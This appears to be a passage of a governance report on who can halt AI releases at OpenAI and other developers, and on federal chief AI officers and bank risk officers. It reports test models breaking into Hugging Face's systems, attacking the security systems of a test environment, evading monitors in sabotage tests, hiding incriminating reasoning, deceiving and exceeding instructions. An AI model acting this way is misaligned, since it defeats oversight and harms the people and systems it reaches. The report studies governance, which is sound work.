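In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan, and they agreed not to object to it in return for written commitments. The main ones on safety appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

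- The committee stays with the nonprofit.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

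The committee's power to halt a release matters because it covers harms outside the Preparedness Framework. A chatbot that worsens its users' mental health wouldn't reach High or Critical in any of the framework's three areas, so the advisory group might have nothing to assess. Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee's concerns include such harms, and under the commitments the committee could halt the chatbot's release.

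It is less clear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval for a release. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticised the original plan, describes the nonprofit in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) as having "approval rights" over safety decisions through the committee. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI couldn't release a model until the committee agreed. But the wording that the campaign quotes from the agreement only lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release, which would mean that a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. Its members would have to learn of the problem, agree on it and intervene before the launch date. The campaign adds that a document from September 2024, which OpenAI hasn't published, apparently sets out the committee's powers more fully.

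Not For Private Gain also raised concerns that the two boards had almost the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. A committee member could therefore have to decide whether to halt a launch plan they had backed as a company director. The commitments gave the nonprofit a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, weren't on the company's board.

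In September 2026, about seven weeks before the one-year deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the required second director. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

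Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He may make the committee more willing to refuse a release. Whether he could stop one on his own depends on the committee's voting rule, which Delaware's list of commitments doesn't include.

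The attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Senior company executives must be available to meet with their offices at least quarterly, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Neither requirement guarantees a meeting with the Safety and Security Committee, so the attorneys general may hear about a disputed model mainly from the people who wanted to release it.

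Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Confidentiality may help the committee, because executives speak more freely in private, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the committee has stopped several releases or none. Kolter said that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". This report classes that as a hold, though "request" is a mild word for a power to halt releases.

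In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework changes little about who decides, and refers to the Preparedness Framework for details. It gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of the most serious risks for EU purposes. It also commits OpenAI to present material changes in the document to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". In 2024, OpenAI had planned a framework for model launches that the committee would approve. Oversight may include approval, but it could also mean a briefing after the company has settled the text.

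### Astra, from the first warning to release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was still developing, was not involved, but its results soon raised a similar concern.

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and it began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

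The Preparedness Framework appears to require more. Under it, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet rated Astra Critical, or that the controls it announced on 7 August were those safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, so the rule constrained the company less than the word "halt" suggests.

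On 18 August, OpenAI described wider measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the other work on Astra. Monitoring alone took about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

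OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI had a Critical model ready for release two weeks after saying it was still working on the new text.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical for cyber capability in *Path to Astra* (2026). During testing, Astra had found flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

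OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems.

The evidence for this decision was mixed. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, with security systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Sol attacked them in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

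OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to mention incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage without being detected, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. Six days later, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical account of the model, to explain that a lack of observed failures in the alignment tests didn't prove that the model was reliable in other settings.

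It matters who made the choice, because careful reviewers could have disagreed on this evidence. One could have approved the release, since Astra behaved better than the model it replaced. Another could have held it until the monitors improved, because OpenAI relied on monitoring as a second line of defence.

### Who decided on Astra

OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September use "we" throughout and don't name the person or body that made any of these decisions. The people who explained the decisions to reporters came from the research side of the company. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the August briefing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, presented the Critical rating.

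If OpenAI followed its own framework, the Safety Advisory Group assessed Astra's safeguards and Altman or his designee approved the release. The wording of OpenAI's 1 September post is weak evidence that it did. OpenAI concludes there that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the test the group has to apply, but anyone at OpenAI drafting the post would have known the phrase.

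There is even less evidence about the Safety and Security Committee. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to a TechCrunch report that appears in Ukrainian as Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), but the report doesn't establish that the committee has used this power. The report adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents and that OpenAI didn't answer a question about his view of the company's approach.

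The committee may have demanded the pauses, agreed to them or heard about them afterwards. Its members probably at least discussed OpenAI's first Critical model, but there is no public evidence that they ordered any of the delays or formally agreed to the release. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders can verify that OpenAI slowed Astra, but not that anyone other than its management had a part in it.

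### The model OpenAI cancelled

Later in September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

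OpenAI's refusal is stronger than those at Google and IBM, whose committees turned down projects before anyone had built them. OpenAI had already trained the model and chosen a month for its launch. Jackson credits the company for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't make it. He has a point even if OpenAI decided well, because later management under more financial pressure could decide differently on similar test results.

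The cancellation also leaves open who has the authority to stop a release. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. OpenAI's management can clearly stop a model when it wants to. But the chief executive may have agreed with all the delays OpenAI chose in August and September, so they don't show what would happen if the advisory group or the committee objected to a release he wanted.

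### When the government asked

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The offices were concerned about security because the model's hacking abilities were close to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

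In a memo telling employees about the plan, Altman wrote that such an arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. So the public knows who asked, who answered for the company, and that he would have preferred to do otherwise, but it knows none of this about Astra.

OpenAI could in theory have refused the White House's request. But Anthropic had just withdrawn access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive. After that, a company would have to expect that an order might follow a request. OpenAI took the initiative in delaying Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

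The government restricted a release that the chief executive wanted to be wider. There is no public example of OpenAI's own committee doing the same, though it may have done so in private. The committee has one advantage over the White House, which is that it can act on harms unrelated to national security.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. If both had to agree, the officer could block a release by withholding consent, which would be more power than OpenAI gives its advisory group.

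Anthropic weakened the policy itself in February 2026. Axios reports that it rolled back its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, on the grounds that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others went ahead. OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals rests on a similar idea. An Anthropic officer who wants a pause in that situation now has to persuade the chief executive that it would do some good, whereas the old commitment would have required one.

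The board of directors has authority over the chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The trust holds a special class of stock for this purpose, and its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company.

This structure limits the influence of shareholders who want a faster release, but it doesn't let the trustees stop a release directly. They would have to elect directors who share their concern, and those directors would have to overrule or replace the chief executive. That could take months, while a release may be days away. The trust is therefore more useful against a chief executive who is repeatedly reckless than against one bad release.

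Four other developers published frameworks in February 2025, and all left the decision with people inside the company. Google DeepMind sent its plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including one for the safety of highly capable AI. Microsoft required final approval from executive officers or their delegates, who would receive a written case for the release. Meta relied on senior decision-makers. xAI planned to name an owner for each risk, which tells staff whom to contact but doesn't by itself give that person the authority to block a release. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks later that year.

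Unlike these arrangements, OpenAI's gives a committee outside the company's management a stated power to halt a release, which is a real advantage on paper. A council of executives can still be effective if its members know the models well, as Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority would predict. But its members work for the chief executive, so it is least reliable when the chief executive wants the launch.

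### A joint board that one partner bypassed

OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve powerful OpenAI models before either company released them. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The test took place in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in late 2022. Microsoft first denied using the model there but later confirmed it.

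The board had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group because a release needed its approval. But Microsoft could run the test without it because Microsoft already had the model and controlled the search engine. A programme office avoids a CAIO's review similarly when it describes an AI purchase as "workflow software" on the form. An assessor should therefore find out who is technically able to release a model to users, and whether the system checks for approval first.

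People within a company may also disagree about what counts as a release. Members of the public used Bing during the Indian trial, and a faulty answer would have affected them whatever Microsoft called the trial. But someone at the company could have thought of it as a small experiment that needed no approval.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and one of the models that played a key part was unreleased. OpenAI has since deactivated that model, according to Fortune (2026). A committee that only decided on releases would have had no chance to prevent the break-in.

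OpenAI's rules cover some internal use. The Preparedness Framework applies to AI agents that OpenAI deploys only internally if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, and a Critical model needs them throughout development. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might evade the people and systems that oversee it.

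It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can limit the company's internal use of a model. Its remit covers both the development and the deployment of models, and it may require safeguards "up to and including halting the release". This could mean that the committee can order any measure short of halting a release, including limits on internal use. It could also mean that the commitments clearly let it stop a release but leave its other powers open to dispute. If the committee ever ordered OpenAI to stop its researchers from using a model, the company's lawyers would probably argue for the second reading.

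OpenAI added firmer internal controls because of Astra. Staff must now run alignment tests on new Astra models, and the results can block their use inside the company. A model that passes goes to a restricted group before it becomes more widely available as a coding agent. In its summary of these controls, OpenAI doesn't say who sets the pass mark or who can make an exception.

The monitoring system that OpenAI described on 18 August has a clearer rule. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An employee therefore doesn't have to convince a director that a training run is dangerous before pausing it. A review board that refuses by default when it has no evidence follows the same principle.

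The rule still depends on the monitors, which Astra could sometimes evade when testers asked it to. It also doesn't specify what happens if the research team is sure that an alarm is false and the safety team isn't, which may be the most important disagreement about an internal stop to settle in advance.

Heavy internal use makes these gaps more serious. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work (Fortune, 2026). An unreleased model can therefore write code, run experiments and handle company systems for months before anyone proposes to release it.

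A company that cancels a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, could still let its own staff use the model. This would comply with the decision of a committee whose only firm power is to halt a release. Cancelling the release would protect the public from people who want to misuse the model, which is a large benefit. But it would do little about a model that breaks out of a test, and a company that couldn't sell the model would have more reason to use it heavily in its own research.

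## Reporting lines, second jobs and budgets

Whether a chief AI officer's (CAIO's) objection to a launch reaches the person who decides depends heavily on what the CAIO's superior wants. Suppose the CAIO in the housing case works for the chief information officer (CIO), who answers to the deputy secretary. The CAIO writes a memo advising against the launch because the tool gives low scores to 15 per cent of qualifying applicants with irregular earnings. The CIO has promised the programme office a working system by 30 September. The CIO can forward the memo, send it back for more analysis, or tell the deputy secretary that "some testing issues remain". The deputy secretary may then approve the launch without knowing that the CAIO opposed it.

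Most of a CAIO's work is advice, which superiors can set aside more easily than the CAIO's formal decisions under M-25-21. If a CAIO refuses a waiver, the refusal stands regardless of who the CAIO reports to. The CAIO's boss also approves the CAIO's staff, writes the CAIO's appraisal and can fill the CAIO's time with other work. The agency head can give the post to someone else.

Reporting directly to the deputy secretary keeps the CIO from filtering what the CAIO says, but it can also give the CAIO less time with their superior. A CIO might see the CAIO every day, while a deputy secretary with fifteen other people to supervise might see the CAIO for half an hour a month. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the deputy secretary is the more overloaded superior. A direct line therefore helps most if the CAIO can use it at short notice, when a launch is a few days away.

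### Officers with two jobs

Most federal CAIOs have another job. In the Stanford study *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched public records for the CAIO at each of 266 federal agencies and interviewed some CAIOs anonymously. By 20 October 2024, 80 agencies had publicly named their officer, including 33 of the 35 largest. Of the 80 officers, 71 (89 per cent) had another role. Twenty-nine per cent of the officers were also CIOs, 15 per cent were also chief data officers, and quite a few held three titles.

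The count covers only officers whom agencies had publicly named, and it dates from the last months of the Biden administration. Agencies might have chosen people already in post because they had to appoint someone quickly. Wang and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, because agencies had known for about a year that the requirement was coming. The practice also continued after the change of administration, for example at the Department of Homeland Security.

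In the interviews, officers defended dual-hatting as practical because money was short and an insider already knew the agency's systems and data. One officer said that organisations may resist creating another senior post and question whether they need it. CAIOs at larger agencies saw the benefits of a full-time post, since answering Congress, oversight bodies and the press takes time away from their other work. A small agency might not have enough work for a full-time CAIO.

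A better argument for also making the CIO the chief AI officer (CAIO) is that the CIO can already refuse an IT contract at the largest agencies and usually has a say in whether a system passes its security checks. A separate CAIO has to persuade the CIO to use these powers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that programme offices propose 20 dangerous tools over several years. A full-time CAIO spots 12 but can't refuse the contracts, and the CIO takes the CAIO's advice half the time, so the agency stops six. A CIO who is also the CAIO has less time for AI and spots only eight, but can refuse all eight. The combined post does better here, but it would do worse if the CIO took a separate CAIO's advice more than two-thirds of the time, or if the separate CAIO had a veto.

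The example assumes that an officer who holds both jobs refuses every dangerous tool they spot. That is less likely if, as CIO, they chose the tool, negotiated the price and promised a delivery date. They would then be reviewing their own purchase, without having to convince anyone in a different job. Making a chief data officer the chief AI officer as well is harder to defend, because it takes up the officer's time without giving them a CIO's power over contracts.

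A dual-hatted officer could also be more willing to refuse than someone whose only post is CAIO, because if the agency head takes away the CAIO title, the officer still has the main job and its salary. This effect would be weaker if the same boss also controls the main job.

The preference for insiders can also leave an agency with a CAIO who knows too little about AI. Only the Justice Department had brought in a CAIO from outside government, a professor of computer science. Wang and colleagues found that 45 of the 80 officers had worked in technology outside government, but fewer had worked on AI. One interviewee thought that the council where CAIOs meet knew too little about AI. An officer who can't question a vendor's claim of 94 per cent agreement with caseworkers has to trust it, and so loses the real authority that expertise can give an adviser.

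### What the office can afford

A CAIO often needs evidence to justify a refusal, and gathering it takes money. Wang and colleagues found only 18 agencies and sub-agencies that explicitly asked for CAIO funding in their budget requests for the 2025 fiscal year. Outside the Defense Department, agencies sought an average of $270,000 for the office. Twenty asked for staff, and none except Defense asked for more than nine people. The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement.

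Suppose an analyst costs $180,000 a year and an outside test of one tool costs $45,000. An office with $270,000 a year can employ one analyst and test two tools. If the agency has 30 high-impact tools, the programme offices that want the other 28 will have to pay for the tests, and will probably choose the testers and the questions too. The CAIO can read the results, but may not have the staff to notice that nobody tested a tool on applicants with irregular earnings.

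These requests may understate what some officers can spend, because an agency can also pay for AI oversight from its general technology budget. A CAIO who is also the CIO can assign existing IT staff to test a tool, which is another advantage of the combined post. But those staff have other systems to run, and in a busy month the CIO has to decide which work to postpone.

The Defense Department sought $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Office, about 1,600 times the average elsewhere. Wang and colleagues treat it as an outlier. The office opened in 2022, before the requirement to name CAIOs, and it has run large data systems used across the department. Of the $435 million, $386 million was for the office's mission and $49 million for its staff. Most of the money was probably for building and running technology, so the figure is little help in estimating how much the office could spend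 on checking whether a tool was safe to use.

### The Pentagon's AI chief gets a new boss

The Pentagon's AI chief was effectively demoted in 2025 despite having a large budget. The department placed its first AI centre under the CIO in 2018. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a successor office, whose head reported directly to the deputy secretary. Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" officer. On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes this as "an effective demotion".

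Michael became the AI chief's boss when his office took over "authority, direction, and control" of the AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Feinberg's memo gave Michael 60 days to produce an AI strategy for the department and three months to recommend changes to the charter that sets out the AI office's powers. He also had 120 days to propose a plan for Advana and the Maven Smart System, two widely used data systems that the AI office ran.

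Supporters and critics mostly argued about whether the move would speed up the use of AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office promised that it would in *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the AI centre, thought that moving the office away from the deputy secretary signalled to the force that "This isn't a priority." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* objected that the move treated AI as a research project. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said that it could now work "much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Mapes works under Michael, so he was unlikely to criticise the move in public.

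The change matters more for an AI chief who wants to slow something down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" in Michael's office, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The team can waive requirements not set by statute and escalate complaints about delays to the deputy secretary. Hegseth named testing and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks".

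Suppose the AI office wants three more weeks to test a tool that sorts drone footage, but a commander wants the tool now. If only department policy requires the test, the commander can ask the team to waive it, and the team can go to the deputy secretary. The AI chief used to report to the deputy secretary but now has to go first to Michael, whose office also houses the team. As the department's CAIO, the AI chief should still be able to reach the deputy secretary through the AI governance board, although M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems.

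None of these accounts describes the AI office refusing a deployment before or after August 2025. The old reporting line may have given the office influence that it never used to stop a deployment. Michael, who has fewer subjects to follow than a deputy secretary, may also read the office's warnings more carefully.

Congress could put the AI chief's reporting line into law, as it did for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. That unit had also reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, which senior officials reportedly said had "impeded its influence", until Congress required its director to report directly to the defense secretary. Even so, Michael now oversees six innovation organisations, including both the unit and the AI office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation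 Reforms*.

### What company officers say about their own position

Company CAIOs describe a stronger position than most federal CAIOs have. In IBM's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*, 57 per cent said they reported directly to the chief executive or the board of directors, and 61 per cent said they controlled their organisation's AI budget. IBM surveyed more than 600 CAIOs in 22 countries and territories in early 2025, with Oxford Economics and the Dubai Future Foundation. IBM sells AI software and advice, and one of the report's five authors was a managing partner at IBM Consulting.

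The two percentages don't show how many officers have both advantages. The share could be anywhere from 18 to 57 per cent, depending on how much the groups overlap. IBM also counts reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the board as one answer, although the two are very different for an officer who wants to stop a project the chief executive favours.

An officer who controls the AI budget can block a project by declining to pay for it, but this power has less effect if the sales department can buy a chatbot with its own money. However, IBM found that 68 per cent of all the chief AI officers it surveyed start AI projects even if they can't measure the effects. Respondents said their companies had created the post mainly to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption, so many of them would be reviewing projects they had started themselves.

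In 2025, 26 per cent of the more than 2,300 organisations IBM contacted had a CAIO. IBM's *The 2026 CEO study* (2026) put the share at 76 per cent. The later figure came from a different sample, 2,000 chief executives, though People Matters presented the change as a one-year rise. The post may have spread quickly, and chief executives may also be readier to say they have one. Both surveys come from the same vendor, so neither is an independent check on the other.

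Digital Journal reported that the CIO still answers to the directors for AI. If so, some CAIOs may formally report to the top of the organization while the directors put their questions about AI to the CIO.

### Chief risk officers in banks

Banks provide a better-measured comparison. A chief risk officer has to restrain colleagues who earn bonuses by taking risks, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 exposed which banks had taken too many. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It considered whether banks might appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers", merely to satisfy supervisors, a concern also familiar from AI governance.

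To test this, they scored each bank's risk management every year on six measures:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

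Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's tail risk, meaning its average share-price loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. This loss averaged 4.7 per cent. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks, had 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the following year, equivalent to an average loss of about 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7 per cent. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2 per cent lower, equivalent to a loss of about 4.1 per cent. The improvement on any one day is modest, but it could be worth a lot to a large bank in a crisis.

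Only 40 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994. By 2008 all of them did, but only about a third had one among their five best-paid executives. Having a CAIO similarly does little now to distinguish one federal agency from another, so an assessor learns more from the officer's rank, pay and access than from the title.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main score doesn't include the reporting line, but Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested it directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They used 2006 data on 85 large US banks and compared their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences such as size and capital. Returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the chief risk officer reported to the board of directors, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, than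 at banks with neither arrangement.

A bank that would otherwise have lost 26 per cent, the average in the sample, would have lost about 2 per cent if its risk officer reported to the board and 54 per cent if the officer reported to the chief executive. But only seven of the 85 banks had the first arrangement and only six had the second, so one unusually lucky or reckless bank in either group could change the result considerably. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, particularly as Aebi and colleagues found the same pattern in the banks' profits.

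They also found that having the risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference to returns. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns than those without one, unless the committee met often. In their main estimate, having a committee lowered returns by about 31 points and each yearly meeting raised them by about 5, so a committee had to meet seven times a year for its net effect to be positive. The exact number deserves little weight, but the finding is a reason to ask how often an AI review board meets as well as who sits on it.

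Neither study proves that stronger risk officers or better reporting lines caused the results. Cautious directors might both choose safer loans and ask the risk officer to report to them. If so, changing the reporting line at a reckless bank would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian crisis didn't strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

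Both teams tried to address this problem. Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from before the crisis, so the losses couldn't have caused them, but they found no valid way to separate the effect of the reporting line from that of other differences between banks. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998, and got similar results. They still think changes in a bank's appetite for risk explain part of the link.

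The comparison with AI is weaker still because a bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, whereas the losses of families who wait three months for rent don't appear in the agency's accounts. A CAIO who reports directly to the agency's head may therefore have a superior with less to lose than a bank's directors had. Risk officers can also express most dangers in money, while a CAIO may have to weigh faster payments against wrongful delays.

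The reason for bypassing the chief executive does apply to AI. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive may want growth while the risk officer wants to limit the risks taken to achieve it, and the same conflict can arise over an AI product. A company's CAIO can go to the directors, if they will listen, but a federal agency has no board of directors, so its CAIO can't bypass the agency's leadership in this way. At OpenAI, an assessor should ask whether the Safety Advisory Group needs the chief executive's permission to take its concerns to the Safety and Security Committee.

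## What the officers are rewarded for

A chief AI officer (CAIO) who can call the deputy secretary at any time may still choose not to, because most CAIOs have to promote AI as well as restrain it, and blocking a tool makes promotion harder. If the housing agency launches its scoring tool on 30 September, the CAIO can report one more AI tool in use. Blocking the launch would spare some families a three-month wait for rent, but they would never know, and the programme office would remember the refusal.

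### Adoption is easier to count

Under M-25-21, a federal CAIO must "champion their agency's AI goals", as quoted by MeriTalk, and oversee compliance with the safeguards. The White House stressed the first task when it called the officers "AI advocates". IBM's survey found the same emphasis in companies.

Agencies also have better numbers for adoption than for restraint. They count their AI uses in a yearly inventory, but M-25-21 doesn't require them to count the tools a CAIO has turned down. Spending is also easy to track. *From Policy to Practice* (Petrosyan and Akinwumi, 2024) cites a rise in federal AI contract commitments from $261 million to $675 million. Veterans Affairs knew how many people used VA GPT but had no error rate for the clinical notes its staff wrote with it.

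Numbers like these are easy to inflate. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company in China that built an AI assistant for its staff. Only 14.8 per cent of them tried it in the first month. The company ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, and threatened those who repeatedly fell short with a fine of about 2 per cent of an average month's pay. In the first month of the order, another 31.2 per cent used the assistant for the first time. But 12 per cent of users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 31 per cent of all queries repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work.

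Three months later, head office halved the target because employees found it too time-consuming, without having looked at what they were typing. Some branches applied the lower target months before others, which let Gong and colleagues compare them. The lower target cut queries by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about nine tenths of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent. A CAIO with a bonus tied to monthly queries would have earned the most under the higher target, when the company was selling less. These results come from one company. The original order got many people there to try the tool, so a usage target can be useful for a while.

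Bonus terms for individual CAIOs are rarely public, and the available pay figures are old. In late 2023, Axios put the most a federal CAIO could earn at $212,100 and the median private package at around $300,000, using figures from Glassdoor. A federal CAIO who hopes to move to a company could therefore gain perhaps $88,000 a year, depending on what companies think of them. If those companies mainly want someone who will speed up adoption, a record of refusals won't help the officer much in getting hired.

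### When an officer gains by refusing

The officer's interest and the organisation's can differ even if both know exactly how risky a project is. Let p be the chance that the project causes harm. Let F be what the officer personally loses if they approve it and it fails, and R what they personally lose by refusing, such as a missed target or an angry superior. The officer gains by refusing when

p × F > R

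For the organisation, H is the harm the project would do, including harm to outsiders, and V is the project's value if nothing goes wrong. It should refuse when

p × H > V

In an invented example, a project has a value of $3 million and a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so the organisation should refuse the project. The officer who decides earns $200,000 a year and would lose half a year's pay if that harm occurred, or a tenth of a year's pay by refusing. Approval therefore has an expected cost to the officer of $5,000 (5 per cent of $100,000), while refusal costs $20,000, so the officer approves the project.

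The officer would refuse a project only if its chance of harm were above 20 per cent (R divided by F), but the organisation should refuse any project above 3 per cent (V divided by H). Every project between those two figures goes ahead when it shouldn't, even though the officer has the power to stop it and has judged the risk correctly.

| Officer's own costs | Officer refuses if the chance of harm is above | Decision at 5 per cent |
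|---|---|---|
| F is half a year's pay, R a tenth of a year's pay | 20 per cent | Approves |
| F rises to two and a half years' pay | 4 per cent | Refuses |
| R falls to a week's pay | 4 per cent | Refuses |
| F rises to ten years' pay | 1 per cent | Refuses |

The decision reverses only if F rises above two years' pay or R falls below about nine days' pay. Lowering R is usually easier, because few employers can take two years' pay from an official, but a deputy secretary can stop counting delayed launches against the CAIO.

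Raising F too far causes the opposite mistake. An officer who expects a failure to end their career, at a cost of ten years' pay, refuses anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm. A tool with a 2 per cent chance has an expected harm of $2 million and is worth $3 million, so refusing it loses $1 million. At the housing agency, part of that loss would fall on families, who would wait longer for their rent money. The federal personnel office's complaint about "overly cautious" agencies may describe officials in this position.

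The officer's rule also leaves out H and V. Suppose F is two and a half years' pay, and two tools are each worth $3 million and have a 5 per cent chance of failing. If they failed, one could do $100 million of harm and the other $1 million. The officer refuses both, although the organisation should want the less harmful one. A penalty that is the same for every failure therefore makes officers as careful about small harms as about large ones. To match the organisation's interest, F would have to grow with the harm and R with the value of what the officer turns down.

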